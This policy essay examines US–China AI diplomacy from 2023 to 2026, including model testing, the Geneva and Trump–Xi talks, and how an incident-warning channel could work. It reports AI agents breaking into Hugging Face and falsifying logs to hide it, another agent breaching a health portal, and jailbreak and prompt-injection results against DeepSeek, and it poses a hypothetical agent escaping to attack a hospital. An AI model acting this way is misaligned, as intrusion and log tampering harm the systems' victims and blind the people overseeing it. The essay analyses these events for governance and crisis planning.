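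A rival could still try to build a hidden flaw into the tools so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such a flaw. Inspections are harder to make safe, because someone who enters a data centre to count chips will also see how its owner protects it. Chinese officials are already suspicious of American plans to track chips, so joint work would do better to begin with software than with anything built into a processor.

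### Chinese models that anyone can download

Keeping China out of testing protects Western secrets, but it may leave Chinese models that people use all over the world less well tested. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments block access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will find the models elsewhere and use them where nobody is watching. He is writing about access, not China's place in the testing network, but a country that depends on Chinese models has the same problem if nobody has tested them properly.

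China's exclusion matters less for its open-weight models, which British and American institutes can download and test without anyone's permission, as they did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Chinese institutes can reach closed American models only through the developer's servers, if at all. The West therefore already knows more about Chinese models than China knows about Western ones, and a joint programme would have to offer the West more than access to Chinese models.

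It cannot test models before their developers publish them. Once an open-weight model is out, its safeguards offer little protection. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AISI that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes, and adds that the same method has worked on closed models whose developers let customers retrain them. If a Chinese model turned out to be dangerously good at biology, a British report a month after its release would help people prepare but would not take the ability away from anyone.

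Tests have found that some Chinese models are easier to misuse than American ones. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The result for agents may matter more in practice, because a hijacked agent harms an honest customer, whereas a criminal can remove a model's refusals anyway.

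The model is now old, and China does not see CAISI as a neutral judge because it belongs to the department that writes the chip controls. Both points also support some kind of joint testing. A government in Africa or South-East Asia choosing between Qwen and an American model might reasonably doubt a report from either Washington or Beijing, and would trust a result more if both had accepted it.

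Chinese developers' safety practices are hard to judge from outside. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded eight AI companies on safety and gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D and Alibaba a D minus. But xAI and Meta also got a D, and the best grade was a C plus. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which counts against firms that report mainly to a regulator. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also joined the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

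Chinese specialists now ask for much the same tests as Western specialists do. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance. The text that China did not sign in Seoul also included setting thresholds for severe risk. Researchers from a think tank under China's industry ministry contributed to the conference's recommendations, as did staff of several companies that would have to apply the thresholds, though the recommendations do not represent any government's position.

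Western institutes could build on this without admitting China to their network. When they find a serious weakness in a Chinese open-weight model, they could tell the developer privately before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with flaws in ordinary software. The developer would learn only about its own model. It could fix the weakness in the next version, though not in copies already downloaded.

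## Government talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, and no others followed until the two governments resumed talks in 2026. By then, the United States had a different president and AI models were much more capable.

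### The Geneva round of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The Chinese side included people from the science ministry and the internet regulator, but its leader, Yang Tao, specialized in US affairs rather than technology and ran the Foreign Ministry's North America department.

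The Americans wanted to talk about risk, while the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper citing Chinese state radio, the two sides also discussed global governance and ways to support AI's development, and Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. On the day of the talks, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

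Chinese officials still spoke of a second round when Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, but it never took place, and neither government has fully explained why. The main reason was probably the American election, since Biden's officials had only months left and Trump's did not resume the talks when they took office. The two sides had also wanted different things from the Geneva talks, and the American delegation had no authority to bargain over chips. Relations were fragile too, and in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima that November came from the leaders themselves.

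### What revived the talks

Fear of AI hacking prompted the new talks. In May 2026, a month after Britain's AISI saw large jumps in the cyber abilities of American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing were discussing guardrails for the most powerful systems. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he expected Google and OpenAI to make "step function" gains like those of Anthropic's Mythos. The Treasury was already working with the eleven largest American banks to fix security flaws, which helps explain why Bessent became the main American negotiator on AI.

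Bessent also said he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. He planned to put American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". A month later he said the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, VOA reports. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Ministers at Bletchley had discussed loss of control mostly as a danger from future models, but after these incidents its victims could describe it firsthand.

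Trump and Xi had agreed in May to open a dialogue, so the break-ins cannot have started the talks, but they did make an agreed channel for warnings look much more useful. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The order of events counts against this explanation too, since the May agreement came before those partnerships.

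### Agreement in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

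In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments would hold their first AI talks under Trump before Xi's 24 September visit to Washington. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the visit and focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

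The White House published its account of what the leaders agreed, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published its own the next day. A ChinaTechNews article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
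| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The sentences are otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated them together and then changed the names. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for applicable technologies, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports. The difference matters because the two names may not mean the same thing. A government that did not want to report an accident could argue that the system was not intelligent enough to count as super intelligence.

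Neither account defines "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for a warning. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News.

China presented the talks as a meeting of equals. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese-sponsored supplement in the Los Angeles Times, reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi's explanation that "reciprocity" meant neither country stands above the other and that "fairness" ruled out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". This position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to spread American values from a position of strength. The disagreement matters little for an incident channel, because both countries need much the same warnings, but it would matter a great deal if they tried to write common rules for testing models.

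### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

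He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This went beyond the September accounts, which mention only views and incidents, but fell far short of joint testing. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text, he said each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

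Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, three days after the new American rule on rented chips. Trump said that both were very interested in SI but thought at least minimal safety measures would be a good thing. Asked by a journalist what those would involve, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Back in Washington the next day, he announced "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. The unwritten understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described that day, is the only specific promise either side has reported.

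Whether the exchange due in November took place depends on whether the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen counts as one. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials, which would be needed to settle how a channel works. Officials may have held one without announcing it, but that would be unusual. China's Commerce Ministry said on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

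Trump and Xi are likely to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said the Americans had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for that meeting. Neither side has published a plan for AI there. Trade may well take up most of the time, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

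### What an incident channel needs

A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a closer model for the planned channel than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some commentators have compared it. The hotline, set up in 1963, was a teleprinter link for leaders in a crisis. Under the 1971 agreement, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they added centres staffed around the clock to handle routine notifications.

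Each government can only tell the other about AI incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries already have parts of such a system. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, which is much too slow if the incident involves an AI agent that is still running. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but the rule covers the victim of an attack better than the developer whose model caused it.

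The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings and expose fewer secrets, but Triolo's would produce warnings earlier, when the other country could still respond.

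Triolo would have dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes, handle messages about misbehaving AI agents, because diplomats without technical training could not interpret them. CAISI would be the obvious American choice, though it belongs to the department that administers export controls. China's CnAISDA links several institutions, so Beijing would have to decide which one handles urgent messages at any hour. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

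Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, has argued for shared terms to describe AI risks and agreed levels of response to them. An invented scale shows what such levels might look like.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An agent escapes from a test, but the developer stops it before it enters anyone else's system | A summary at the next regular meeting |
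| Intrusion | An agent enters a system in the other country | Technical staff send a warning within hours |
| Serious harm | A hospital, bank or power grid stops working | An immediate warning, and ministers speak the same day |
| Strategic danger | An agent reaches nuclear command systems | The leaders speak at once |

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach the leaders in cases like the last one. She distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The scale works better for accidents, because a government that ordered an attack would not report it.

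### A hypothetical case: an agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company testing an AI agent accidentally leaves it connected to the internet. The agent looks for more computing power, breaks into a Chengdu hospital's network and overloads the servers that hold patients' records. The company notices the traffic three hours later and stops the agent.

A duty to report makes the company call the responsible office in Washington, when it might otherwise say nothing for days while its lawyers work out who could sue. The office's staff need to know which systems the agent entered and what it changed. Given what happened at Hugging Face, they cannot simply trust the agent's own logs, so they compare them with records the agent could not alter, such as those of the company's internet provider.

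Next they have to decide whether to warn China. If the threshold is unauthorised access, they have to send a warning. If it is serious harm, they can't tell whether it has been met, because only the hospital knows whether doctors have lost access to the records. A threshold based on harm depends on information that the receiver has and the sender lacks. This is a good reason to prefer Triolo's trigger, even though it would lead to more messages about break-ins that turn out to be harmless.

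The warning can be short. It gives the time, the internet addresses, instructions for removing anything the agent left behind, and confirmation that the company has stopped the agent. It need not name the model or explain how the company trained it. Deciding how much to disclose about the security flaw the agent used is harder. The hospital wants to fix the flaw, but American hospitals may run the same software, and a full description would show Chinese intelligence how to attack them. Washington could tell the software's maker first and meanwhile advise the hospital to disconnect the affected service.

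Chinese officials must then judge whether it was an accident, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would say the same thing. They have more reason to believe a warning that arrives before they find the intrusion than an explanation that comes after they complain.

If the hospital notices the attack first, its staff will see that it came from an American data centre and may well suspect the US government. A channel between the two governments would let Beijing ask Washington about it. But if American companies have no duty to report such incidents, Washington may not know what happened, and saying so would sound evasive.

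The case is harder if the model is Chinese and the target is American. A Chinese company that runs a closed model can report what the model did, but many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Someone in a third country could be running one on rented servers when it breaks into a hospital's network in Ohio, and Beijing would know nothing about it. A promise by each country to report on its own models therefore works much better for models that run on their developers' servers than for models that anyone can download.

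The system also fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. An AI channel would be more likely to work if technicians used it every month for minor matters, because answering a serious warning would then not require a political decision.

### How much the relationship can bear

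Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

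The record since 2023 mostly supports McGuire. After Geneva, Lima and three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. None of these agreements slows either country down. But McGuire's limit is a judgement about present conditions, and the July break-ins have already made a channel easier to argue for than it was in Geneva. A worse accident could loosen the limit further or tighten it.

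Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to keep its lead in chips while it seeks global cooperation. He thinks the lead allows more time for safety work and gives Washington something to negotiate with. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also benefit its business. Keeping the lead is compatible with only some kinds of agreement. Beijing can accept warnings about runaway agents while it is behind, since a warning helps the weaker side at least as much as the stronger one. It has far less reason to accept a limit on training that would keep it behind.

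Both governments also refuse to slow down. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. Two months later, on the trip that produced his "joint guardrails", he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were already using in cyber-attacks, Reuters reported in The Straits Times.

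Xi uses gentler language. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that he told Trump in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that he described their economic competition as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. He has not offered to hold back Chinese developers, and China would have little reason to do so while it is behind.

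Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that each government could explain how it sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. This is a modest aim that neither position rules out. Even so, the exchange would be new if it included details of recent incidents, because no Bletchley text contains a request for such details.

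### Two governments instead of twenty-eight

A channel between two governments has advantages over a summit. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a warning system between the two countries would cover most of the likely sources of a serious accident. Officials from the two countries can also discuss secrets that neither side would mention in front of 26 other governments, and they do not need wording that every summit participant will accept. The Bletchley Declaration stayed general because its signatories had to find common ground, whereas an incident channel has to be specific enough for the people who run it to know when to use it.

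The disadvantage of a channel between Washington and Beijing is that the victims may be in other countries. One of the break-ins that made the channel look necessary was in Australia, and it would not have helped officials in Canberra. The United States could warn an ally through its existing security links. But if a Chinese AI agent got into a Kenyan hospital's systems, there might be nobody responsible for warning Kenya, unless Beijing chose to do so through WAICO or the embassy.

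The arrangement also depends on Trump and Xi personally, which is a poor basis for a system that should outlast them. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a cybercrime dialogue with a hotline in 2015, but it lapsed within a few years under the next president. A summit of many countries survives a quarrel between two of them more easily, because the others still want to meet.

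Britain brought the two governments together in 2023 but has no seat in their dialogue. It could still help define what counts as a serious incident, since AISI has tested both American and Chinese models. Britain relies on voluntary arrangements with the companies, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on its market to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Brussels may therefore learn of an American accident that Beijing would hear about only if Washington chose to disclose it.

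Britain and the EU could each ask Washington for copies of the warnings it sends and receives, or propose their own lines to Beijing using the same definitions. Beijing might prefer the second option because it would deal with Europeans directly instead of through the Americans. Britain and the EU will also attend the Miami summit as G20 members, but on the agenda Patrick describes, they may have to wait to hear what Trump and Xi said to each other.
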